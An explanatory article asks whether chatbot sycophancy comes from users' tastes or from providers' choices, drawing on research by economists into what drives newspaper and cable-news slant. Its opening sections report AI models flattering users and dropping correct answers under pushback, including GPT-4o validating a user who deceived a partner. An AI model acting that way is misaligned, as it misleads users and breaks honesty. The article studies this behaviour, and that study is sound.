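# Is AI Sycophancy Driven by Supply or by Demand?

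## Chatbot sycophancy and the two kinds of cause

AI sycophancy is the tendency of a chatbot to agree with, validate or flatter a user more than the evidence or good judgement supports. It is easiest to see when two users describe the same quarrel from opposite sides. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) gives the example of a mother and her 15-year-old. The 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to get angry at her for going out to a sports bar without making dinner. The mother asks whether it was wrong to go out with coworkers before making dinner for her child and a cousin, and she gets the same verdict as the 15-year-old, "not at fault".

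Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, ran the same kind of test on 1,591 quarrels from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. In every case, the readers had sided with the person posting. The researchers had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's side, then asked 11 models for a one-word verdict on each version. On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of the pairs. The models couldn't answer that nobody was at fault, so some of those paired verdicts may be defensible, though the forum's readers had picked a clear side each time.

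The cause of this behavior is disputed. Users may reward agreement. Providers, the companies that train chatbots and offer them to users, may choose to build agreeable products. Or training may turn a mild preference for agreement into a strong tendency that nobody asked for.

### What counts as sycophancy

The word "sycophancy" is borrowed from human conduct, where a sycophant flatters someone powerful for personal gain. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that a chatbot has no such motive. Its excess agreement comes from training data, training objectives and design choices. Any motive therefore has to lie with the people who use or build the system.

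Substantive sycophancy shifts the content of an answer toward what the user believes or is inclined to do. A model may give the right answer to a sum and abandon it when the user objects, or it may say only true things but leave out the arguments against the user's side. Social sycophancy affirms the user's actions, feelings or self-image, whether or not a factual claim is involved. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a user admits to pretending to be unemployed to a partner of two years, and GPT-4o's reply credits the user with a genuine desire to understand the relationship. LaMontagne, in *AI Sycophancy*, describes a similar distinction drawn by researchers at MIT between "numerical" sycophancy, which moves the answer toward the user's belief, and "verbal" sycophancy, which appears in flattery, reassurance and tone.

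Politeness differs from sycophancy because a polite answer can deliver an unwelcome verdict gently without changing it. The line between them is hard to draw in practice, and *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as a failure at that line, between getting on with the user and keeping to the truth. Experts disagree about where the line is. For *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), 106 researchers rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while language that conveys deference to the user averaged only 0.21.

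Justified agreement is not sycophancy either. A model should tell users when they are right and correct its own mistakes when users object to them. Failing to distinguish justified agreement from sycophancy has distorted at least one well-known measurement.

### Measures that disagree

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy and found that the term covered very different behaviours. Forty-four of the papers dealt with models openly giving in on checkable facts, while only five dealt with quiet emotional comforting, such as leaving out feedback that might hurt. They also note that Google's Gemini came out least sycophantic on the ELEPHANT benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) but most sycophantic on another benchmark, *SycEval*. For SycEval, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked three models mathematical and medical questions, pushed back on the answers, and counted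 how often the models changed them. Ye and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that SycEval measures giving in on facts, while ELEPHANT measures validation, vagueness and acceptance of the user's framing.

That explanation is sound, but SycEval suggests a simpler one as well. Gemini changed its answer from wrong to right in 53.22% of cases and from right to wrong in only 9.25%, for a total of 62.47%. Its rate of harmful changes, from right to wrong, was the lowest of the three models. If justified agreement is excluded, Gemini does well on both tests. The two teams also tested different versions, one using Gemini 1.5 Pro and the other Gemini 1.5 Flash.

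Rankings are fragile in other ways. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) audits *SycEval* and reports that an untested detail in the wording of the prompts can decide which model looks more sycophantic. The order has also changed with newer models. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro among the most sycophantic models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the least sycophantic. How researchers access a model matters too. Most studies use developer access, which lets programs send questions to a model directly. Klem and Peters put the same Reddit conflicts to four models through both developer access and the consumer apps. Pooled over four kinds of social sycophancy, the rates were as follows.

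| Model | Developer access | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Claude is the least sycophantic of the four in the first column and the second most sycophantic in the second.

Finding out whether providers or users account for sycophancy requires comparing models, and the results can differ between facts and personal advice. The causes may differ too. A user who wants a sum done correctly has little reason to enjoy a model giving in, while a user describing a quarrel may well enjoy being told they were in the right. Providers now train specifically against giving way on facts, as Ye and colleagues note, but they may have the opposite incentive in emotional conversations. A finding about sycophancy in general could therefore easily hold for only one kind.

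### Where tastes and decisions enter

Building an assistant takes several steps. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The provider chooses this text, and users have not yet expressed any preferences. The second is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example conversations that show how an assistant should answer. The provider also chooses these examples, which it writes, buys or generates.

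Preference training brings in users' tastes indirectly. People called raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. In the best-known version, a second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to score new answers, and the provider then adjusts the assistant toward high scores. Raters need not be users of the product, and the provider selects and instructs them. Their choices lean slightly toward affirmation. In the preference data on advice questions that Cheng and colleagues examined, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user, against 33% of the rejected ones.

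Before release, the provider also writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation in the app. Klem and Peters think these instructions, which often ask for warmth, may explain why three of the four apps were more sycophantic than the same provider's developer access. Their design cannot separate the effect of the system prompt from that of other app features. DeepSeek's app was less sycophantic than its developer access, which shows that the product layer can also reduce sycophancy. The last step is release testing, in which the provider checks the finished model and decides whether to ship it. Users' tastes can influence this step if the provider tries the model out on users and tracks what they rate highly or keep using. The provider still decides how much weight to give those signals against other tests.

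In Ye and colleagues' survey, 88.7% of researchers agreed that preference training is the primary cause of sycophancy, and 74.5% agreed that users prefer sycophantic answers. Until recently, few people had tested the first opinion by measuring sycophancy at earlier stages of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three sycophancy tests on copies of three small open models, published by their developers after each stage. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, each model already scored at least 92% as high as it would after preference training. On ELEPHANT's measures of social sycophancy, scores rose from 41–53% after pretraining to 75–84% after fine-tuning. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

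Yang and colleagues suggest that developers' choices of data may therefore be more responsible for sycophancy than human preferences are. Their measurements are careful, but this conclusion is less secure. Larger models that had themselves been through preference training generated much of the fine-tuning data, so, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the data may already have reflected raters' preferences. Developers may also choose warm, agreeable example conversations because users like them, so finding the stage at which sycophancy appears does not settle whose preferences caused it.

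### Demand and supply as counterfactuals

In a trivial sense, the provider causes all of a chatbot's behaviour, since nobody else trains it. The words "demand" and "supply" are useful only if they mean something narrower, and the clearest way to define them is to ask what would happen if one factor changed while the other stayed the same.

Demand is what users prefer, as shown by what they choose, keep using, pay for or rate highly. Supply is what the provider decides, for whatever reason: profit, the owner's views, cost, reputation or oversight. Write *S*(*T*, *A*) for the amount of sycophancy that results from users' tastes *T* and the provider's aims *A*. The demand effect of a change in tastes from *T* to *T′* is

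*S*(*T′*, *A*) − *S*(*T*, *A*),

and the supply effect of a change in aims from *A* to *A′* is

*S*(*T*, *A′*) − *S*(*T*, *A*).

Supply and demand can both affect sycophancy in the same case. Suppose a provider cares only about revenue and gives users exactly as much agreement as they like. If users came to dislike flattery, the provider would cut it, so there is a demand effect. If the provider came to care about its reputation for accuracy and accepted some loss of revenue, it would also cut flattery, so there is a supply effect. Because the two work together, there is no good way to say what percentage of the sycophancy is due to each, but one can still ask how much a change in either would affect it.

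The definitions also allow the third explanation, in which training overshoots. Suppose users' preferred level, the amount of agreement at which they like the product best, is modest, and the provider wants to supply just that. A training process that exaggerates small leanings in the raters' choices could still produce a model more sycophantic than either party wants. A weaker taste for agreement would make the model less sycophantic, because training would have less of a leaning to exaggerate, but it would be wrong to say that users were getting what they asked for.

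### The level and the differences

People in this debate often conflate two questions, why chatbots are sycophantic at all (the level) and why some are more sycophantic than others (the differences). In Cheng and colleagues' two-sided test, the level is the 48% average, and the differences are the spread across models, from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Meta's small Llama-3-8B.

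The answers can be quite different. If people everywhere enjoy agreement to the same degree, that taste could raise every chatbot's sycophancy but could not by itself explain any of the gap between 15% and 68%. The gap would have to come from something that varies, such as the providers' data, skill or priorities, or the kind of customer each one serves. Likewise, even if providers account for most of the differences, users' tastes could still keep the overall level high.

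The level of sycophancy is also harder to measure, because it requires a standard for how much affirmation is right. For open-ended advice, Cheng and colleagues used human answers as the standard and subtracted the human rate from the model's. The models validated the user in 72% of cases and people did so in 22%, an excess of 50 percentage points. A reader who thinks the human advisers were too harsh would put the excess lower. That disagreement doesn't affect the difference between two models tested on the same questions, because the human rate cancels out.

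### The parallel with news

Economists had to separate the same two causes when studying the press. A newspaper's slant, the political leaning in its choice of words or stories, may be meant to please its readers or to serve its owner, and the two motives can produce identical pages. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro studied why some American newspapers lean further than others, and their methods are a natural starting point for studying chatbots.

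The parallel is limited mainly because an owner's slant pushes one view on everybody, while sycophancy gives each user their own view back. An owner who wanted a chatbot to side with parents would want the mother and the 15-year-old to read the same verdict, so the chatbot would pass the two-sided test. Political conviction, the motive that critics of press owners usually have in mind, is therefore a poor explanation for sycophancy. The main remaining supply-side explanations are revenue, cost, reputation and oversight.

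The limit affects measurement too. A newspaper prints one text for all its readers, so a researcher can score that text for slant. A chatbot produces a separate text for each user, and if it agrees equally with left-wing and right-wing users, its average slant is zero. The researcher can detect sycophancy only by asking the same question while varying the user.

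## How economists separated readers' tastes from owners' views in newspapers

American regulators have long limited how many news outlets one company may own because they assume that owners' views shape the news, so that many owners produce many viewpoints. In their slides for *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Gentzkow and Shapiro quote the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, as holding this belief "even without the benefit of conclusive empirical evidence". Evidence was scarce because earlier researchers had mostly collected and coded articles by hand. One of those studies covered ten newspapers. Gentzkow and Shapiro tested the assumption on 433 daily newspapers, which accounted for 74% of the country's daily circulation.

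Gentzkow and Shapiro scored each newspaper's slant and used sales figures to estimate which slant would have sold the most copies. They then checked whether ownership explained any differences in slant that readers' politics did not.

### Scoring slant by vocabulary

The federal tax on the property of people who have died is called the "estate tax" or the "death tax". Opponents coined "death tax", and Republican staff trained members of Congress to say it. In the 2005 Congressional Record, the transcript of proceedings in Congress, Republicans used "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times. Democrats used "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Newspapers differ in the same way. The Washington Post, which has a more liberal reputation than the Washington Times, printed "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax" that year, compared with 1.3 times as often in the Washington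 Times.

The parties' wording differed even more on Social Security, the public pension system, which President Bush wanted to reform. The Republican consultant Frank Luntz advised candidates to say "personal accounts" and never "private accounts." Gentzkow and Shapiro's slides list 542 uses of "private account" by Democrats and 5 by Republicans, and 48 uses of "personal account" by Democrats and 184 by Republicans.

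To find such phrases without picking them by hand, the economists counted every two-word and three-word phrase in the Record by party. They dropped phrases that newspapers hardly ever print, such as parliamentary formulas, and very common ones, such as "third quarter". They then kept the 500 two-word and 500 three-word phrases with the highest chi-squared statistic, which measures how strongly the counts contradict the assumption that both parties are equally likely to use a phrase. A simple ratio of Republican to Democratic uses would have favoured phrases that one Republican said once and no Democrat said.

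The next step turns 1,000 counts into one number. As a measure of each politician's ideology, Gentzkow and Shapiro took George W. Bush's share of the two-party vote in the politician's district or state in 2004. For each phrase *p*, they fitted a straight line relating that share to how often politicians used the phrase. The line has an intercept *a*ₚ and a slope *b*ₚ, and the slope is positive for phrases that politicians from Republican areas use more. If *f*ₚ is the phrase's share of all the partisan phrases in a newspaper, the newspaper's slant is

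*ŷ* = Σ *b*ₚ(*f*ₚ − *a*ₚ) / Σ *b*ₚ²,

where both sums run over the 1,000 phrases. The result is on the scale of a vote share. A slant of 0.47 means that the paper's vocabulary resembles that of a politician whose constituents gave Bush 47% of their votes. The index can place one paper to the left or right of another, but it has no point that stands for unbiased reporting.

The economists searched two newspaper databases for the phrases in articles from 2005, leaving out opinion pieces and Associated Press stories as far as the databases allowed. The average paper used the phrases more than 13,000 times. When they checked the search results for seven phrases, 71% were news stories that the paper had produced itself and 22% were possibly or clearly opinion. "Death tax" best illustrates the method but is one of the less reliable phrases, since about half of its appearances were in opinion pieces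 and 36% were inside quotation marks.

The index had a correlation of 0.61 with the Bush vote among members of Congress, whose ideology the economists could observe. Newspapers have no comparable measure of ideology, so the economists compared the index with ratings of larger papers by users of Mondo Times, a media directory. That correlation was a modest 0.40, but the users were also judging opinion pages, and most papers had only a few ratings.

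### A model of readers and owners

Gentzkow and Shapiro write the value that a household gets from reading a paper as

*u* = *ū* − *γ*(*y* − *ideal*)² + *ε*.

Here *y* is the paper's slant, and *ideal* is the preferred slant in the household's zip code. *ū* covers everything else about the paper that appeals to people there, and *ε* is the household's individual taste. *γ* sets how much readers mind a mismatch between the paper's slant and the preferred one. Because the model squares the distance between them, a paper twice as far from the preferred slant loses four times as much appeal. The household reads the paper if *u* is zero or more.

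The preferred level depends on local politics through *ideal* = *α* + *βr*, where *r* measures how Republican the zip code is. If *β* is positive, more Republican places prefer more right-leaning news. The model does not specify why readers would want this.

On the owner's side, the authors assume that every copy sold earns the same amount, so the slant that maximises circulation also maximises profit. Write *best* for that slant in the paper's market as a whole. The slant that the paper adopts is then

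*y* = *ρ*₀ + *ρ*₁ × *best* + *μ*,

where *μ* is the owner's effect and is the same for all of that owner's papers. An owner who cares only about profit picks the best slant exactly, which means *ρ*₀ = 0, *ρ*₁ = 1 and *μ* = 0.

Other values describe departures from the most profitable position. If *ρ*₀ were −0.05 and the other two values stayed the same, every paper would sit 0.05 to the left of that position. This might happen if journalists across the country leaned left and publishers let them slant their coverage. If *ρ*₁ were 0.5, papers would reflect only half of the difference in taste between cities. A positive *μ* means that one owner's papers all lean further right than one would expect from their readers' tastes. In the terms of the previous section, *ρ*₁ describes the demand effect, and differences in *μ* between owners describe a supply effect.

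Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in the working-paper version of *What Drives Media Slant?*, derive a similar equation by assuming that an owner wants both profit and a paper that reflects the owner's views. The owner chooses a weighted average of the most profitable slant and the slant the owner prefers. The most profitable slant gets more weight when each reader brings in more money and when readers more strongly dislike a paper whose slant differs from their own views. An owner's politics should therefore affect slant most where following them loses the least profit.

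### What circulation reveals about readers

To estimate how much readers value a match between a paper's slant and their own politics for the model, Gentzkow and Shapiro compared a paper's sales across zip codes within a single market, usually a metropolitan area, where the same paper reaches both Republican and Democratic suburbs. If readers want a match, a right-leaning paper should sell relatively better in the Republican suburbs and a left-leaning paper in the Democratic ones. Comparing cities would not provide this estimate, because publishers in conservative cities may already have moved their papers to the right, and a paper may sell well at home because it has the local news and no competitor.

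Voting data were not available by zip code, so the economists used the share of political donations that went to Republicans, measured by number rather than dollar amount. They left out zip codes with fewer than 20 donors. In California, where they could check this measure against party registration, the correlation was 0.65.

Expanding the squared term in the model shows how the comparison works. Putting *α* + *βr* in place of *ideal* gives

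−*γ*(*y* − *α* − *βr*)² = −*γ*(*y* − *α*)² + 2*γβyr* − 2*γαβr* − *γβ*²*r*².

The first term on the right does not contain *r*, so it is the same in every zip code that a given paper serves. The authors gave each paper a separate constant in each market, which economists call a fixed effect. This constant absorbs that term, along with the paper's quality and general popularity in the area. The key remaining term is *yr*, the product of slant and local politics. A positive coefficient on it means that right-leaning papers do relatively better in more Republican places.

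The authors also controlled for income, education, race, population density and other features of each zip code, and for how these compared with the rest of the market. A newspaper in a largely Black city, for instance, may serve Black readers well for reasons unrelated to politics. Across 290 newspapers and 16,043 pairings of a newspaper with a zip code, the coefficient was 9.4 (standard error 2.8). It stayed positive, at 14.6 (standard error 6.0), in a comparison of only newspapers sold in the same zip code.

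Noise in the slant scores makes this coefficient too small, because a newspaper that scores as right-leaning by accident has no special appeal to Republicans. To correct for this, the authors used an instrument, a factor that moves with true slant but is unrelated to the errors in the scores. Their instrument was the Republican share of the 2004 presidential vote in the newspaper's home market, multiplied by *r*. In effect, they replaced each newspaper's measured slant with the slant predicted from its home market's politics. The coefficient rose to 24.7, about 2.6 times its earlier size.

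The instrument would give misleading results if papers from Republican cities appealed to Republican suburbs for reasons other than slant, such as more coverage of churches or hunting. The demographic controls may not remove all of that effect. The instrument is also slightly weak statistically, with an F-statistic of 8.8, where econometricians commonly ask for at least 10. The coefficient is positive and significant even without the instrument, so the finding that readers prefer a match does not depend on it, though the estimated strength of that preference does.

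That strength determines how much profit an owner would lose by ignoring readers. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that a newspaper would lose about 18% of its variable profit by moving one standard deviation from its most profitable slant. A standard deviation is about 0.04 on the index, or roughly two-thirds of the distance between the Washington Post and the Washington Times. Their earlier working paper put the loss at only 3%, and *What Drives the Political Slant of Daily Newspapers?* (2007), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), gives that figure.

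The *Supplement to "What Drives Media Slant?"* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) traces most of the increase to the decision to drop zip codes where a paper sold no copies. The published model uses logarithms and cannot handle zero sales. Leaving those places out makes sense if they lay outside the paper's delivery area. If people there could have bought the paper but did not want it, leaving them out discards evidence about taste. The 18% has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the direction of the effect of readers' taste is much better established than its size.

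### Separating owners from places

Gentzkow and Shapiro then looked at the slant publishers had chosen. They could calculate the most profitable slant directly for only 290 papers, so they used the Republican vote share in each paper's market as a proxy, which let them include 429 papers. They left out USA Today, the Christian Science Monitor, the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times, which do not serve a single local market.

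Newspapers' slant was 0.015 higher, more than a third of a standard deviation, where the local Republican vote share was 10 percentage points higher. Vote share accounted for nearly 20% of the variation in measured slant.

The same pattern could arise if newspapers persuade their readers. To check, the economists used church attendance as an instrument for readers' politics. Religious areas vote more Republican, and the attendance data came from a survey conducted between 1972 and 1998, so a newspaper's slant in 2005 could hardly have affected attendance. Using only the part of the vote share that church attendance predicts, they estimated the effect of readers' politics at 0.161, against 0.146 in the simple comparison. If the papers' influence on voters had produced most of the pattern, the estimate should have fallen sharply. The new estimate is much less precise, though, with a standard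 error of 0.061.

Church attendance is also an imperfect instrument. Many of the most Republican phrases concern embryonic stem cells, a subject that may get more coverage in devout areas regardless of the newspaper's politics. Such coverage would still respond to readers, but more to their interests than to their opinions. The instrument also cannot rule out that devout areas supply devout reporters.

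Owners might also buy newspapers in places that already share their views, which would make an owner's influence look like the readers'. The study tested this by comparing newspapers that have the same owner but different markets. The New York Times Company, for example, owned newspapers in New York City, where Bush won 28% of the vote, in Sarasota, Florida, where he won 54%, and in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where he won 67%. Among newspapers with the same owner, the relation between slant and readers' politics was as strong as before, at 0.160, so owners' choices about where to buy do not explain it.

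If owners impose their views, two papers with the same owner should resemble each other more than their readers' politics would predict. Of the 429 papers in the sample, 346 shared an owner with another. The correlation between a paper's slant and the average slant of its owner's other papers was 0.29. This could arise without owners' influence, because newspaper groups tend to buy papers near one another, and neighbouring papers cover the same state politics in similar words. After controlling for readers' politics and the state, the correlation fell to 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant.

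In the working paper, owners appeared to account for 13% of the variation in slant with no adjustment, 10% after adjusting for readers' politics, 6% after also adjusting for region, and none after adjusting for state. The published article puts the last figure at 4%, which is still not distinguishable from zero. Adjusting for state could hide some of an owner's influence. If an owner has newspapers in only one state and shifts them all to the right, part of that shift will look like a feature of the state. To avoid this, the authors rely on owners with newspapers in different states. Half of the groups with several newspapers in the sample spanned more than two states.

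Political donations gave them a more direct measure of owners' views. The correlation between slant and the share of donations going to Republicans was −0.04 among executives of newspaper groups, 0.29 among executives of independent papers, and 0.01 among the companies themselves. None was statistically significant. The supplement adds controls for readers' politics, and all three coefficients are then negative, so papers with more Republican donors leaned, if anything, slightly further left. With only 18 groups, 13 independent papers and 8 companies, these comparisons could easily miss a moderate influence.

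Changes of ownership would be a better test, since the readers stay the same while the owner changes. The working paper examines three deals between 2000 and 2002, including the Tribune Company's purchase of the owner of the Los Angeles Times. If owners set slant, the acquired newspapers' slant should have moved toward that of the buyer's other newspapers. The gap narrowed somewhat in two cases and widened in the third, but none of the changes was significant. One of the comparisons involved only one acquired newspaper, so the results are weak evidence for or against owners' influence.

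### The average paper and the spread between papers

The main estimates of the published article are these.

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Slant of the average paper | 0.473 | 0.002 |
| Most profitable slant for the average paper | 0.460 | 0.005 |
| Share of variation within states from readers' politics | 22% | 4 points |
| Share of variation within states from owners | 4% | 5 points |

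The first two rows show whether American newspapers as a whole lean further one way than their readers would like. The average paper was 0.013 to the right of its most profitable position, about a third of a standard deviation. The gap is too large to be explained by sampling error but small in practical terms. This suggests that forces pushing the whole press in one direction, such as a shared outlook among journalists or pressure from the party in power, have little effect.

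Whether the press appears to lean left depends on the benchmark. In the working paper, newspapers' average slant was 0.47, well below the average Republican vote share of 0.53 in their markets. The press would appear to lean left if judged by the vote. But the most profitable slant was also below 0.53, so newspapers could sound like left-of-centre politicians and still give their readers what they wanted.

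The last two rows of the table concern why some papers lean further than others. The variance of measured slant within states would fall by 22% if every market had the same politics, and by 4% if one company owned every paper. Gentzkow and Shapiro reject the hypothesis that readers and owners account for equal shares of the variance (p = 0.003). The percentages describe the spread between papers, so they do not divide any one paper's slant into a part due to readers and a part due to the owner.

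The two answers come from separate tests, and either could have been different without changing the other. If all owners shared one ideology and moved their papers equally far to the right, owners would explain none of the differences in slant between papers, yet the average paper would be far from its most profitable slant. If half the owners moved their papers left and half moved them right, the average slant could still be the most profitable one, even though owners explained much of the variation.

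The answer about the level of slant rests on stronger assumptions than the answer about differences, which needs only the pattern of slant across markets and owners. It requires locating the most profitable slant, which depends on the squared-distance formula and on the assumption that alternatives to the newspaper are equally attractive in Republican and Democratic zip codes. If conservatives had better alternatives on television, they would read fewer newspapers for that reason. Under the model, their lower readership would imply that the papers were too liberal for them, so the estimate of the most profitable slant would be too far to the right.

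The working paper also compares how strongly slant responds to readers' politics with how strongly it would respond if publishers cared only about profit. The demand estimates predicted a coefficient of 0.10, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.37. The actual coefficient was 0.146, which is within that interval, so the two are statistically compatible. The point estimates alone suggest that papers followed local politics more closely than profit required, so something besides catering to readers may contribute to the pattern.

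A newspaper's slant might match local opinion because its journalists share their neighbours' views and write accordingly. Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that publishers would not let this override readers' tastes. Reporters' and editors' pay comes to roughly 10% of a typical paper's variable profit, while a slant one standard deviation from the most profitable one costs 18%. Hiring journalists willing to write what readers want would therefore be worthwhile unless they cost over 180% more than local ones. That figure is as uncertain as the 18% it is based on. The working paper used an earlier loss estimate of about 3% and arrived at a premium of only 36%.

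Stories from the papers' Washington bureaus provide better evidence. Their writers mostly live in Washington, but the slant of their stories still followed the politics of readers back home. *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026) also finds that journalists have a limited effect on average slant. It estimates that average slant would shift by just 0.04 standard deviations if Democrats, Republicans and non-partisans each wrote a third of the articles. The study combines the preferences of each outlet's owners, editors, advertisers and readers, so it does not show which group matters most.

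The study also tested for pressure from local politicians. Papers in states with a Republican governor were no further to the right than their readers' politics would predict.

### How much of the spread is noise

If readers explain about 20% of the variation and owners 4%, more than three-quarters is left unexplained, and much of that may be noise. A correlation of 0.61 between the index and politicians' actual ideology means that ideology explains 0.61², or 37%, of the variation in politicians' scores. The other 63% is noise, such as which bills a politician happened to speak about. Gentzkow and Shapiro propose as a benchmark that the same share of the variation among newspapers is noise.

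On that assumption, only 37% of the measured variation is real, so dividing the percentages by 0.37 gives shares of the real variation in slant. The result for readers is 60%, as reported in the working paper, and the same calculation for owners gives about 10%. Readers' politics would then explain most of the real differences between papers. The ratio between readers and owners would stay the same, because noise reduces both percentages by the same factor.

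The rescaling also widens the uncertainty about owners. The 95% confidence interval around the 4% extends to about 13% of measured variation, which becomes about a third of true variation. The data are therefore consistent with anything from no owner influence to a substantial one, though smaller than the readers'.

The benchmark is a guess, since nobody can observe a newspaper's true slant. The measure might be less noisy for newspapers than for politicians, because newspapers print far more words than one person speaks in Congress. It might also be noisier, because the index uses phrases drawn from speeches in Congress, and a newspaper near a national forest will write about national forests (one of the Republican phrases) whatever its politics. The circulation data support the estimate that 63% of the variation in measured slant is noise. Correcting for that much noise should multiply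 the coefficient on the match between readers and newspapers by 1/(1 − 0.63), or 2.7, and using the instrument multiplied it by 2.6.

### Where the inference is weaker

Nearly all the papers were local monopolies. Only 29 were in cities with competing papers, and leaving those out barely changed the results. A monopolist who wants the largest circulation aims at the average reader in the market. Competitors may do better by serving different readers, as the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer predicted in 2005. Papers in cities with competition were further from the average reader's taste, but the difference was not significant. The study therefore provides little evidence about markets where several firms compete for the same people.

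The main results also cover only a single year. As a partial check, the authors used a preliminary version of the index for 2000 and 2004 and found that newspapers moved to the right where voters had moved to the right. They warn that this could reflect newspapers influencing voters. Their comparison of zip codes has a similar weakness, because they had nothing like church attendance to isolate the politics of individual neighbourhoods.

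The media partly shape readers' tastes. Widmer, Abed Meraim and colleagues (2022), in *Media Slant is Contagious*, found that the cable channel Fox News pushed local newspapers to the right between 1995 and 2008, apparently in large part by changing local residents' political preferences. The effect took several years to appear. The finding supports the idea that newspapers follow their readers, but it also means that a demand effect can begin with another outlet's decision about what to supply.

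The index covers news pages and averages over every political subject for a year, so it can miss some of an owner's influence. An owner with strong opinions can put them on the editorial page, which Gentzkow and Shapiro tried to exclude. An owner can also intervene only on the few stories that affect the business, which would barely change a count of 1,000 phrases. Gentzkow and Shapiro acknowledge this and cite a study that found papers covered the 1996 Telecommunications Act more favourably when their parent companies stood to gain from it.

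The method's most serious limit is that it cannot separate the influence of someone who owns a single paper from noise, because it identifies an owner's effect from similarities among papers in a group. The sample also omits the four national papers, which an owner who wanted to influence national politics would have most reason to buy. Its largest groups were chains such as Gannett, with 91 papers, whose managers may have had no political programme to impose. A small owner share shows that the owners of 2005 differed little in their effect on slant, but not how far a paper would move if someone with strong convictions bought it and was willing to lose money.

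## Evidence that owners do shape the news

Gentzkow and Shapiro's estimate that owners account for 4% of the variation in newspaper slant comes almost entirely from local daily papers in one year. The evidence from television is different. In the 2000s, three cable news channels (CNN, Fox News and MSNBC) reached most American cable subscribers, so each channel's decisions affected a large audience. In local television, a few companies bought stations in dozens of cities, and researchers could compare a station's broadcasts before and after a sale.

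### Channel numbers and the influence of Fox News

Fox News viewers may vote Republican because of what they watch, or they may watch Fox because they are already Republicans. To measure the channel's influence, *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used Fox's channel number, which differs between local cable systems, as an instrument for viewing. People looking for something to watch tend to start among the low numbers, where the most popular channels are, and often stop before they reach the high ones. They therefore watch Fox more when it is channel 25 than when it is channel 65.

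This method works only if cable companies did not give Fox better numbers in conservative places. Fox and MSNBC launched in the mid-1990s, when cable companies were adding many channels at once and often gave each newcomer the next free number. The companies then mostly left the numbers alone to avoid confusing customers. Martin and Yurukoglu found that Fox's number did not predict how a county had voted in 1996, before Fox had any real audience. They also found that Fox's number on the local cable system predicted how much people watched Fox among cable subscribers, but not among nearby satellite subscribers, who see the same channel numbers everywhere in the country.

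Households watched about 2.5 more minutes of Fox a week where its channel number was one standard deviation lower. That extra viewing raised the Republican share of the 2008 presidential vote by about 0.3 percentage points among people who watched because of the lower number. The estimate is statistically significant in comparisons of zip codes in the same state. It is about as large in comparisons of zip codes in the same county, but there the confidence interval includes zero. The estimate for MSNBC was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

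### A model in which viewing changes the viewer

Martin and Yurukoglu also wanted to know which slant would have attracted the largest audience, and for this they built a model of viewers' choices. Each viewer divides the 168 hours of the week between the news channels and everything else. Watching channel *c* for *T*_c hours is worth *γ*_c log(1 + *T*_c), so each extra hour is worth less than the one before. Some viewers have no interest in a channel at all, which means that *γ*_c is zero. The probability that a viewer has some interest depends on age, income and similar traits, on the channel number, and on the term

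−*η*(*channel* − *viewer*)²,

where *channel* and *viewer* are positions on a left–right scale. The squared term works as it does in the newspaper model.

Unlike the newspaper model, this one lets the news change people's politics. A viewer's position in the following year is

(*viewer* + *ρ* Σ *T*_c × *channel*_c) / (1 + *ρ* Σ *T*_c),

plus a random shock, where the sums run over the channels. This is a weighted average of the viewer's old position and the positions of the channels, and a channel gets more weight the longer the viewer watches it. The effect of channel numbers on votes largely determines the estimate of *ρ*, the strength of influence. Any further association between watching and voting goes into *η*, the taste for like-minded news.

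Someone who watches a channel for an hour a week moves about 5% of the way to its position in a year. In 2008, an average viewer who shared Fox's position was about 45% more likely to watch Fox than MSNBC. These effects reinforce each other, because watching a channel moves viewers closer to its position and so makes it more appealing to them. Viewers' tastes may therefore partly reflect what the channels chose to broadcast in earlier years.

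### The gap between Fox's slant and its audience

For each year from 2000 to 2008, Martin and Yurukoglu calculated the position that would have given each channel its largest audience if the other two had stayed where they were. All three positions were close to the political centre. Fox was well to the right of its own best position. Moving to the centre would have raised average viewing of Fox by 5 minutes a week in 2000 and by 35 minutes in 2008, compared with actual viewing of about 60 minutes.

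Martin and Yurukoglu also calculated which position would have won the most votes for the party that each channel might favour. Fox was close to the best position for Republicans and had moved slightly past it by 2008. CNN and MSNBC were far from the best position for Democrats.

An owner who gave up viewers to help a party would produce this pattern, but so might an owner who cared only about money. Fox earned 64% of its revenue in 2015 from the fees that cable companies pay to carry it. A cable company may pay more for a distinctive channel than for a third centrist one, especially if some customers would cancel their subscriptions if the distinctive channel were dropped. A small, loyal audience could then be worth more than a large, casual one. If so, Fox's slant would still follow demand, but viewers who bring in more money would count for more.

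Advertisers are another possible reason, since they may pay more to reach certain groups, such as people with high incomes. But that example does not fit Fox well. In the model's simulations, people with incomes above $85,000 watched about 30 minutes of Fox a week, while lower income groups watched 73 to 81 minutes.

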